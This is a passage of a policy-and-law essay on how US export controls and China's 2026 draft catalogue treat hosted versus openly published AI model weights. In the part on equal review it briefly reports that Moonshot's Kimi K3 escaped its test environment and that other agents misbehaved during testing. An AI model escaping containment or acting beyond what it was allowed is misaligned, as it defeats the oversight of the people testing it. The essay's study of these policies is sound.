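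Section 734.7 did offer a much more drastic way out. If Anthropic had posted the weights for anyone to download and pass on, the weights would no longer have been subject to the EAR. The power in section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, so that part of the order would no longer have applied to them. On BIS's traditional reading, posting them would not have needed a license either.

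A company under a direct order would have taken a serious risk by relying on the exemption. The other ground for the letter comes from a statute, which BIS could have tried to use to write a special rule for AI models, as it did for gun files. Posting the weights would also have destroyed most of what Anthropic sells and let anyone use a model with Mythos's hacking abilities without the filters in dispute. Nothing suggests that the company considered doing so. Still, under the regulation the government cited, Anthropic needed permission to answer a Canadian's question through a filter but probably didn't need permission to release the whole model publicly.

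### The customer lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with developers in Canada, had lost access to Fable, on which it had built its product. It sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as well as the main sanctions statute and the law on how agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also said no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Entry 4E091, the classification BIS had written for AI models in 2025, covered only weights.

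In its complaint, Legion also argued that the Berman Amendment protected Fable. The amendment bars presidents from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which they use to impose sanctions, to control "informational materials." Much like section 734.7, it is meant to keep the government from blocking the flow of published ideas across borders.

The argument faced two difficulties. First, Lutnick's letter relied on export-control law, but the Berman Amendment limits only the sanctions statute. The amendment would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on its sanctions powers to defend the order. Second, Legion would have had to show that Fable is informational material. The Harvard essay describes the sanctions exception as covering material that already exists, whereas Fable generates an answer only after someone asks for it. Weights that a developer had already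 posted might fit that description more easily.

Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. As a result, no court decided whether the government had the power to issue the order.

### The voluntary review shown to companies in August

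Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models.

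Officials showed the finished framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it, so public knowledge of it comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. While the government tests a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

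*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the exemption covered open models made by American companies. The review was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part even for their closed models, because those might not be advanced enough.

The review is officially voluntary. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky. The Center for American Progress calls it a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only." That description is fair for companies that sell access to a leading closed model, because BIS has already shown that it can shut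 such a service down overnight.

The threat is much weaker against a company that publishes its weights. The framework's request to submit models did not cover such a company, and an "is informed" letter sent after publication would come too late, because the model would no longer be subject to the EAR and other people would already have copies. Developers who publish their weights therefore benefit from two exemptions, one in an unpublished White House document and the other in a decades-old regulation.

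The leading companies would probably gain much less from avoiding a 30-day wait than they earn by keeping their weights private. The exemption matters more to a developer that already releases some models openly and keeps others closed.

The general EAR test in section 734.7 usually depends on whether the material is already public. The framework's review happens before release, while the model is still private, so an exemption for open models must depend on what the developer plans to do. A company could promise to publish the weights, skip the review, and then keep them private. The accounts of the framework do not explain what would happen in that case.

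The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that on the day of the briefings, officials told companies they were considering adding open models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the most advanced models. That would remove most of the reward for publishing frontier models, while weaker open models would stay exempt.

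Nobody outside the briefings can check whether the change went through, because the framework that decides whether an open-weight model is exempt has not been published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on September 9 that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. CBS News reported that it was still secret the next day. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found on October 13 that it remained unpublished and that it was still unclear which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticism.

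### Restrictions on Chinese open models

The framework was never likely to affect Chinese developers much, since they have little reason to seek the US government's goodwill. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the Commerce Department had considered other measures, including supply-chain restrictions and adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. It also reports that in 2025 the administration had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

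By early August the department had not gone ahead with restrictions on Chinese open models. Officials had wanted the restrictions as retaliation for what they saw as the theft of American models' abilities through distillation. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and its own open-weight models, had campaigned against them along with the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The question remained unsettled, and officials were complaining more loudly about distillation.

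The publication exemption would also have limited the effect of a blacklisting. The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to the listed organization, so it would not by itself stop an American from downloading weights that a Chinese company had posted. It could require an American engineer to get a license before privately sending that company a correction to its code, but she would not need one to post the correction on a public website. PGP, Inc.'s programmers were in much the same position in 1997.

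### Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2

Two versions of a Meta model show how the August exemption treats similar products differently. Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available over the internet on July 9 but did not release its weights. On August 5, Meta disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, through a mistake in the testing company's setup, and had altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

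As officials presented the framework, the government could review a closed model like 1.1 if it were advanced enough, but 1.2 would be exempt because Meta intended to publish it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that this makes no sense, because if the older model could break into another company's systems, the government has at least as much reason to test the newer one, and Meta's choice of business model does not make it safer.

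The example is slightly weaker than MacCarthy suggests. Muse Spark 1.1 came out before the framework was ready, so it never went through the review, and Ramkumar's report leaves it doubtful that Meta's closed models would qualify. But the inconsistency remains even if neither version is advanced enough, because any developer that builds a sufficiently advanced model can avoid the review by planning to publish it.

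### The case for equal review

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that open and closed models both pose foreseeable risks and should face the same tests, but calls banning open models a terrible idea. Agents built on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic had misbehaved during testing that summer, as had Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which escaped its test environment.

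A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through distillation or further training, and nobody treats that as a reason to omit the safeguards. His comparison overstates the similarity, because a company that hosts its model can watch for such attempts and close the account, while a person with a copy of the weights can work undisturbed.

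The government can also use the review to learn what a model can do, whereas the objection assumes that the review exists to check safeguards. For an open model, that means testing it with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. A month before release is the last useful time to discover alarming capabilities in an open model, because its developer can't switch it off later, as the developer of a closed model can. In this respect, equal review would matter more for open models.

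MacCarthy also wants to ban dangerous models that fail the review and to enforce the ban against the platforms that host them. The ban would go well beyond the present framework, under which companies volunteer for testing. It would also face stronger free-speech objections, since it would stop developers from publishing. MacCarthy argues that requiring every model sold in the United States to pass the same review would give the US government more to bargain with in safety talks with China.

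### The open-weight developers' case

Supporters of open models make three main arguments, about competition, security research and access. On competition, they say open weights let small companies build products without depending on a few large suppliers. PYMNTS notes that banks and retailers like open models because they can adapt them, run them privately and control where their data goes. A review designed for OpenAI could also be hard on a small developer, which might not have a secure facility to keep its model in for a month.

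The administration had sympathized with these developers before. The *2025 AI Action Plan* had a section on encouraging open-weight AI, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials wanted more American alternatives to Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But many of the best open models are Chinese, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, warned that the exemption could help their makers.

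The argument from security research is much the same as the one BIS gave in January 2025, that outsiders can study an open model without its developer's permission. The argument is fairly strong for hacking, because defenders need to know what attackers' tools can do.

The June order gave developers of open models their best evidence that such models provide more reliable access. Customers around the world lost Fable within hours because of a dispute they had no part in. HSF Kramer advised businesses to plan for suddenly losing American AI tools they depend on. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it regardless of what the Commerce Department wrote to the model's developer.

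These are good reasons to let people publish models and to be wary of letting officials switch them off, but weaker reasons to exempt the most capable open models from a test before release. A review of frontier models alone would spare most small developers, and outside researchers would get the weights a month later. The delay would be more serious if officials could extend it indefinitely or refuse to say what they had found, which is a reasonable fear given the secrecy of the framework.

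Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed a compromise. According to the company blog SmarterX, its plan starts with monitored use over the internet and widens access in stages as evidence of safety accumulates, up to full publication of the weights. Export law does not fit this plan well. If BIS sent the developer an "is informed" letter, the developer would need a license to give the weights to a few foreign testers along the way, but probably not to skip straight to publication.

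## China's 2026 draft export controls on AI

On October 16, 2026, China proposed rules that would treat the open release of a powerful AI model as an export. The developer would need permission to publish, just as Ron Fouchier needed it in the Netherlands, but the government promises to grant it almost automatically. A developer would usually have to apply for an ordinary license to give the same model privately to one foreign company.

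The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technology exports that are banned or require permission. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) carries the announcement by the commerce and science ministries. The Commerce Ministry explained the draft to reporters the same day, and CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) carries its answers in full. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling the revision "a routine part of technology trade management."

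### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Across all three fields, the draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26. A company may apply for a license to export a restricted technology, but not a prohibited one.

The draft would prohibit exports of the core technologies of large models trained on "core data," Chinese law's term for the country's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A lower category is called "important data." The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and of high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) built mainly for defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

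The restricted items include models trained on important data, whatever their size, and AI technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. They also include the core technology of the most advanced large models. The journalist Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three conditions, any one of which is enough to restrict a model:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the American rule of 2025;
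- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are largely the same thing as its weights;
- its capabilities rank in the global top ten.

The draft's limits for agents are just as detailed. One restricts planning technology that can divide a job into a chain of at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and succeed at 90% or more of the steps.

Rong applied the conditions for large models to several Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. However, Rong expects the draft to have no real effect on DeepSeek's model or the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, because anyone can already download their weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would be exempt only if Baidu published it.

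The top-ten condition can also end controls on a closed model when other developers make progress. Suppose a Chinese company has a closed model with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that ranks tenth. If a rival releases a better model, the company's model drops to eleventh and no longer meets any of the three conditions. The floating threshold in the 2025 American rule worked similarly but moved only when someone published a model's weights. Under the Chinese draft, a new closed model would have the same effect as an open one. Published rankings often disagree, so the ministries' choice of ranking would decide some cases.

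A model above either of the fixed limits would stay restricted however far it fell in the rankings. The Commerce Ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but officials would have to decide to do so.

### The registration duty already in force

The bans and license requirements are only proposals, but the announcement immediately required companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. This requirement covers even exports started but not finished by October 16, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

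A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The company has to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the export. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

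Registration is much less demanding than licensing. The announcement requires companies to register before they export, but it doesn't mention approval or a waiting period. The requirement covers technologies the draft would prohibit as well as those it would restrict. As written, it could therefore allow a company to register and then export something that the final catalogue will ban.

The government has other ways to stop a deal it dislikes. Rong describes the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, whose company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy the company that December for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that the deal was over.

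Rong thinks the Manus case was a major reason for the new controls, and the duty to register a change to foreign control fits that explanation. The draft tightly restricts foreign companies from buying Chinese technology but would do little to stop them from getting it for free. If Manus had published its agent, Meta could have downloaded the technology without buying the company.

### Hosted access, private licenses, overseas deployment and open release

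The Commerce Ministry says that a business arrangement counts as an export if restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The table applies this test to a large model that the draft would restrict but not prohibit.

| What the developer does | Does it export the model? | Permission needed under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No | None |
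| Publishes the model as open source | Yes | Automatic |
| Runs the model on its own cloud computers abroad | Yes | Automatic, if officials consider the risk controllable |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | Yes | Ordinary license |
| Licenses the weights privately to a foreign company | Yes | Ordinary license |

The draft restricts hosted access least, requiring no permission for it. A Chinese company that makes its money from hosted access would therefore have no legal reason to publish its weights. The US government took the opposite position on hosted access in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a license before letting foreigners use Fable.

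A developer would need permission to release a model openly, but the draft would no longer control the model once it was published, because the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise distinguishes models that are already open, which the draft would not control, from future open releases, which would get automatic permission.

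Private licensing would face the strictest requirements. Suppose a hospital group in Malaysia wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers to avoid sending patient records to an outside company. The developer would have to apply for a license to install the model there, and officials could refuse. If the developer published the model instead, permission would be automatic, and anyone, including the hospital group, could download the weights.

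American law penalizes limited sharing in the same way, but the Chinese draft softens the penalty in some cases. Automatic permission would also cover technology that a company exports for joint research using overseas resources. A Chinese laboratory might therefore be able to share a restricted model with research partners abroad without the promise to publish that an American university normally has to make to keep its exemption. The ministry also promises easier treatment for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

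Under one of the ministry's exceptions, putting a lightweight version of a restricted model on a user's device is not an export of the model. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own test, which is whether technology has crossed the border, because the device then holds a copy of some weights that may have come from China. The ministry may think a lightweight version is too weak to matter, in which case the exception depends on what the model can do rather than on that test.

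The draft's rules on biomedicine show that the drafters could have treated private licensing more leniently. A company would get automatic permission to license certain methods for finding new drug targets to a foreign partner, and the draft would not control the licensing of some cell and gene therapy platforms at all. For AI, the draft would give automatic permission to open release instead. The announcement also mentions the exclusion for public technology only in connection with AI, although the draft would prohibit exports of some technology involving dangerous microbes.

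The ministry favors open release deliberately, saying it wants to support an open-source AI ecosystem, whereas American export law rewards publishing largely by accident. Chinese companies have also used open models to win customers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes their progress to lower prices and better capabilities, and says the draft could let them keep expanding while Beijing watches transfers of sensitive technology more closely.

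### Whether automatic permission is a real check

If a developer had to file before publishing, officials would know which company was about to release a restricted model and could ask what data it had used. The White House framework shown to companies in August did not require even a filing for open models.

The questions on the current registration form suit a sale better than an open release. A published model has no single recipient or destination, and often no price. A developer could say what it was publishing and when, but not who would use it or for what.

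The ministry has not said whether it could refuse permission for an open release. It says a company can, for the most part, export as soon as it reports, which leaves officials no time to test a model and suggests that they would not judge each release on its merits. They might still reject a filing that was incomplete or that covered technology in the prohibited category. They could also pressure the company informally, as the Manus case suggests, but they would have to act before the release.

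Automatic permission is therefore closer to advance notice than to advance approval. It is a stronger check than the American rule for encryption source code, because it applies before publication and the government could probably tighten it without rewriting the whole system. But as the ministry describes it, a company could normally still publish a model with alarming abilities.

The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian defends openness in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. It argues that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer resources, so many research groups and governments could test open models and reproduce any problems they found. This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine models, but it is not a reason to make them wait until after the release.

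### Protected data and offensive cyber tools

Companies probably could not use the automatic route for prohibited technologies. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that once the rules take effect, companies cannot export prohibited technologies and can seek permission only for restricted ones. A company could not lawfully publish a model trained on core data, or a specialized system for producing malware, just by calling it open source.

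The draft only restricts models trained on important data. The ministry offers automatic permission for the open release of AI technology in general and does not say that these models are an exception. If they are not, a company would need an ordinary license to give such a model to one foreign customer under a confidentiality agreement but could publish it with automatic permission. That would be an odd result for a rule meant to protect data, because people can sometimes extract training data from a model's weights, and publication would let anyone try.

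The same problem arises with technology for finding software vulnerabilities, which is also restricted. Automatic permission for open release would make it available to attackers as well as defenders, while a Chinese security company that wanted to share it only with a trusted foreign partner might have to wait for a license.

General-purpose models make the line between the two categories less clear. The ministry proposes to prohibit exports of malware-writing technology to keep it away from "non-state actors" and other malicious users. But a large model trained to write ordinary software may also be able to write malware. If the prohibition covers only specialized systems, a developer could publish a general model with the same ability with automatic permission. If it covers any model that can write malware, it could stop Chinese companies from releasing their best models openly, even though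 the ministry says it wants to encourage such releases.

The announcement excludes AI technology that has already become public from the controls, without limiting the exclusion to restricted items or lawful releases. If someone illegally published a prohibited malware system, the government could punish that person, but the wording suggests that the controls would no longer cover other people's exports of the same system.

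### DeepSeek, MiniMax and GLM-5.3

On October 22, six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese AI companies, had completed the new registration. The account, Yuyuan Tantian, said the companies had also completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad, but it did not name the models.

The English translation in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) states that the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights," which sounds as if the government gave them permission. The Chinese text says only that they registered and then completed the releases and licensing, which fits an announcement that requires registration but not approval. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions about the report.

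If the report is accurate, registration delayed neither company by more than a few days. The report also suggests that developers or officials treat an open release as something to register, although the announcement's list of situations does not mention open source. An open-source license could count as licensing for use abroad, since it allows people abroad to use the technology. The two registrations do not show how the government would treat a more dangerous model. A state-affiliated account also had good reason to publicize cases that went smoothly, because investors and foreign analysts were asking whether China was blocking AI exports.

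Another Chinese developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model available for download at about the time of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (October 22, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, so it is unclear whether Z.ai registered. It would not have needed to if it had finished the release before October 16. Either way, the weights are now public, and the draft would not restrict them, whatever GLM-5.3 can do.

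### From the talks of mid-2026 to the final catalogue

The draft is much milder toward open models than some of the options officials had considered. They began closed-door talks in June about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that the talks also covered unreleased models.

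Gradient Flow advised businesses that depended on Chinese open models to have a backup supplier, because future models might not be immediately available abroad with downloadable weights. The bans in the October draft depend on sensitive data or particular uses, so they do not cover all advanced models. A model restricted only because of its size or ranking could still be exported worldwide with automatic permission.

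The companies probably helped bring about this result. The ministry says it listened to leading companies before publishing the draft. Liu Hongmei and her colleague Liu Jing told Yuyuan Tantian that the published version reflected many concerns companies had raised at meetings, and that the drafters kept adjusting the technical limits as the industry advanced. Companies now want clearer instructions on how to comply. The rules on open release need clarifying because neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers define "open source." Some developers let anyone download their weights but restrict how people may use them, and it is not obvious that such releases would qualify.

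The comment period closed on November 15. The announcement set no date for the final catalogue, and companies must keep registering exports until it takes effect.

This interim period creates its own incentive to publish. The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain but gives no cutoff date, so a company that expects the final catalogue to restrict or prohibit its technology could register and release it now, then argue that it was already public when the controls began. The ministries could remove the incentive by counting only technology that was public before October 16, but they would then have to decide how to treat anything DeepSeek and MiniMax published after that date.

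## Whether the exemptions change what developers release

China's draft gives companies a reason to publish restricted models before the final catalogue takes effect, but that does not mean any company has acted on it. An exemption causes a release only if the law rewards publishing, the developer knows this, and the developer would otherwise have kept the material private or shared it more narrowly. In fields from encryption to AI, the law often does reward publishing, and some organizations clearly know it. There is much less evidence that this changes what they release, and almost none for the most advanced AI models.

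PGP, Inc. remains the clearest case of an exemption affecting a release. It printed its code in 1997 because the rules exempted books, but the exemption mainly determined the form of publication. Phil Zimmermann had wanted the program to spread around the world since 1991.

### The Linux Foundation's advice to work in public

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, first published its guide *US Export Controls and Open Source Technology* in July 2020. Its section *The EAR and Open Source Software* calls open-source technologies "advantageous" because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt most of them.

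In another part, *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities*, the foundation advises projects to keep technical conversations public, warning that a private exchange of technical information may not count as "publicly available" under the EAR. It says private conversations are normal, but that projects should publish the decisions and outcomes.

The foundation extends this advice to security flaws reported in confidence, suggesting that the project consider publishing the exchange once a fix is available. Publication is less dangerous by then, but many users may not have installed the fix, and the exchange may explain the flaw better than the repaired code does. The legal reason for publishing is also weaker than it was in 2020, because the US cyber rule that took effect in 2022 exempts the know-how in a genuine vulnerability report even if nobody publishes it.

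One of the foundation's own projects, the CD Foundation, had been more direct a year earlier, after the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its trade blacklist. Its *CDF Openness Guidelines* (2019) told contributors to discuss technical questions on public mailing lists, open calls and other open forums, because working in public "affords us exceptions to regulations other closed organizations may have to address differently."

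These organizations cite the exemption when they ask people to move private conversations into the open, but their advice is for projects that already publish their code. Neither organization tells a company to open a product it would otherwise keep secret. They also recommend openness because it helps projects collaborate.

### RISC-V International's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is an instruction set, the basic commands that a computer chip can carry out. Researchers at Berkeley began developing it in 2010 and published the first description in 2011. Anyone may design chips that use it without paying a fee. In March 2020 the nonprofit that maintains the standard moved its incorporation from the United States to Switzerland.

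The organization's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters before the move that its work had faced no restrictions, but that members were worried about "possible geopolitical disruption." In the same interview, carried by the South China Morning Post, she said people around the world had told the foundation they would be more comfortable if it were not incorporated in the United States. RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* likewise says the move eased uncertainty about the future and did not circumvent any existing restriction. It adds that intellectual property in the public domain "has not been subject to export control." The organization also says it did not move because of any one country, which is hard to reconcile with Redmond's account.

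RISC-V International therefore knew about the exemption, but its members still worried about where the organization was based because the US government could change the rules that protected the published standard. The exemption does not explain why RISC-V was open. Its developers had published it almost nine years before the move, and a standard meant for chipmakers everywhere has to be public anyway.

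### The reasons developers give for releasing model weights

Developers of open-weight AI models mostly give commercial reasons for their releases. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes one as saying that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard," which makes it easier for the company to build later innovations into its own products. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel writes that OpenAI said Chinese open-weight models had helped motivate it to release its gpt-oss models.

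Chinese laboratories have several reasons to release models openly. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the laboratories' researchers see open releases as a way to gain credibility abroad and build a community that improves the models. The companies hope that people who use a free model will later pay for related services. Competition also encourages open releases. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, after the success of open rivals.

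A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies another reason to release weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it did not have enough computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that limited computing power makes this strategy more attractive but does not fully explain it. American export controls helped cause the shortage, so export law probably encourages Chinese companies to release weights. But it does so by restricting chips, and would have the same effect without a publication exemption.

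The Chinese government also encourages openness. Meinhardt and colleagues trace its support for open-source AI back to at least 2017, but find that it has mostly created favorable conditions rather than paid developers directly. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists five causes of the Chinese releases:

- cheaper training;
- international prestige;
- a wish to undercut American companies' revenue;
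- state-backed capital that can absorb the costs;
- a long-term plan to spread Chinese cloud services.

None of these developers lists relief from export licensing as a reason for publishing weights. This is only weak evidence that it plays no part, because a company that published partly to avoid regulators would have little reason to say so.

Alibaba's decisions are more informative because they changed while the American exemption stayed the same. Early in 2026 the company kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then released the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) attributes the first decision mainly to business reasons, since Alibaba has a large cloud service to sell. With the later release, Alibaba asked other companies hosting the model for a share of their revenue.

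### GLM-5.2 and the order to Anthropic

On June 13, 2026, the day after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.2. Its founder, Tang Jie, wrote that frontier intelligence "belongs to everyone" and regretted that "certain frontier models" had suddenly become restricted. The company opened the model to paying subscribers at 5:21, the same time of day that Anthropic had received the order. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) interprets this as a deliberate reply, which seems very likely.

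Subscribers received online access that day, which Z.ai could have withdrawn as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. According to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), the company published the weights on June 16. They came under the MIT license, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model. The model's page, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, advertises "no regional limits" and "technical access without borders."

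Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the timing was not a coincidence. They also point to Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published an open model a day later, and to the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

Z.ai probably timed and worded its announcement to exploit the order, but most likely it already planned to publish GLM-5.2. A model with 753 billion parameters takes a long time to train, and Z.ai had a history of releasing open models. It published GLM-4.5 under the same MIT license in July 2025, and it released GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 before the order. The order may have brought the release of GLM-5.2 forward by a few days, though there is no public evidence of that.

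The legal benefit that Z.ai and Sakana advertised also applied to their customers, who had just seen Fable disappear. Each sudden restriction on a closed model makes customers value weights they can keep, which could lead to more open releases. Developers would then be releasing weights because customers fear losing a service, rather than to avoid a license.

Tang argued more broadly in an internal memo that security comes from wide participation and oversight, not from technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* notes that this position benefits his company commercially, because its models spread by being free.

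### Why the leading American companies kept their best models closed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could reduce their exposure to export controls by publishing their strongest models, but all three keep those models closed. OpenAI and Google publish some weights, but only for less capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. Neither company published its weights to get around the restrictions.

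Money is the obvious explanation. Once weights are public, any company with enough computers can sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running it. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through one service in June, most of them charging $1.40 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $4.40 for a million of output. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, sending three million tokens and receiving one million would cost $8.60 with GLM-5.2 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Some of the difference comes from quality and running costs, but OpenAI could hardly keep charging $45 if nine other companies were selling the same model.

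The companies would also lose control over how people use their models. The new filter that helped Anthropic regain permission to offer Fable would not have stopped someone who already had the weights, because they could run the model without the filter.

This evidence counts only weakly against the idea that exemptions drive frontier releases, because companies that sold access over the internet had little to gain from an exemption before June 2026. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 could make open source an "escape hatch," especially for countries outside the favored group of allies. But when the rule came out, no existing model met its threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the government never enforced the rule.

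The order of June 2026 created a much larger reward, but it lasted less than three weeks and was open only to a company willing to defy the government.

### When an exemption could tip the decision

An exemption is more likely to matter to a developer that has less to lose by publishing. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) describe this choice mathematically in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. A developer can charge for a closed model but must pay a regulatory penalty. If it opens the model enough to qualify for an exemption, it avoids the penalty but earns only indirect rewards, such as reputation. Opening the model also helps another company adapt and improve it.

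Suppose that only full openness earns the exemption, and compare it with a release that is almost completely closed. In their equations, the developer does better by opening the model if

*p* > *a*(1 + *s* − *c* − *r*) − *r*(1 − *c*)/2.

Here *a* is the model's performance before anyone adapts it, and *s* is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model. The cost of hosting is *c* and the reputational reward is *r*, both per unit of performance. The table uses invented values of *s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.8.

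| Model's performance | Penalty that makes the developer open it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None needed |
| 1.0 | More than 0.24 |
| 1.5 | More than 0.54 |
| 2.0 | No penalty is enough |

In the last row, the developer would lose money by publishing the model. If the penalty exceeded what the developer could earn from a closed release, it would take the model off the market instead of publishing it.

Part of this result follows from an assumption that releasing a model openly costs more as the model gets stronger, because the developer has more documentation and safety work to do. But the general pattern fits the market, where the strongest models tend to be closed and open ones trail them by several months. Qiu and colleagues get that pattern even with no penalty, so it does not show that regulation caused weaker models to be open more often.

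Delay works in much the same way. Suppose a model stays competitive for ten months and would earn its developer 10 a month as a hosted service, or 3 a month from related services if published. A license requirement that blocked all hosted sales for one month would reduce the hosted total from 100 to 90, compared with 30 from publishing. The developer would earn more by publishing only if it expected to wait more than seven months for the license. For a weaker company that earned 4 a month from hosting, the threshold would be two and a half months. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the company can publish immediately without a license.

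An older model is in a similar position to the weaker company's model. It may have only a few profitable months left, and free rivals may already match it, so even a short wait could use up most of its remaining value. A refusal is in effect an endless delay, so it would give even a strong developer more reason to publish than a 30-day review would. A company with large government contracts or other products to protect might still decide not to publish.

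Developers can also start calling a product open source without changing much about how they release it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies could restructure their work as open source to use an exemption in the EU's AI Act, while withholding parts of the technology or adding restrictive licenses. This practice, known as open-washing, would let a company benefit from the exemption while giving outsiders little of value. The warning is not evidence that the exemption has already had this effect.

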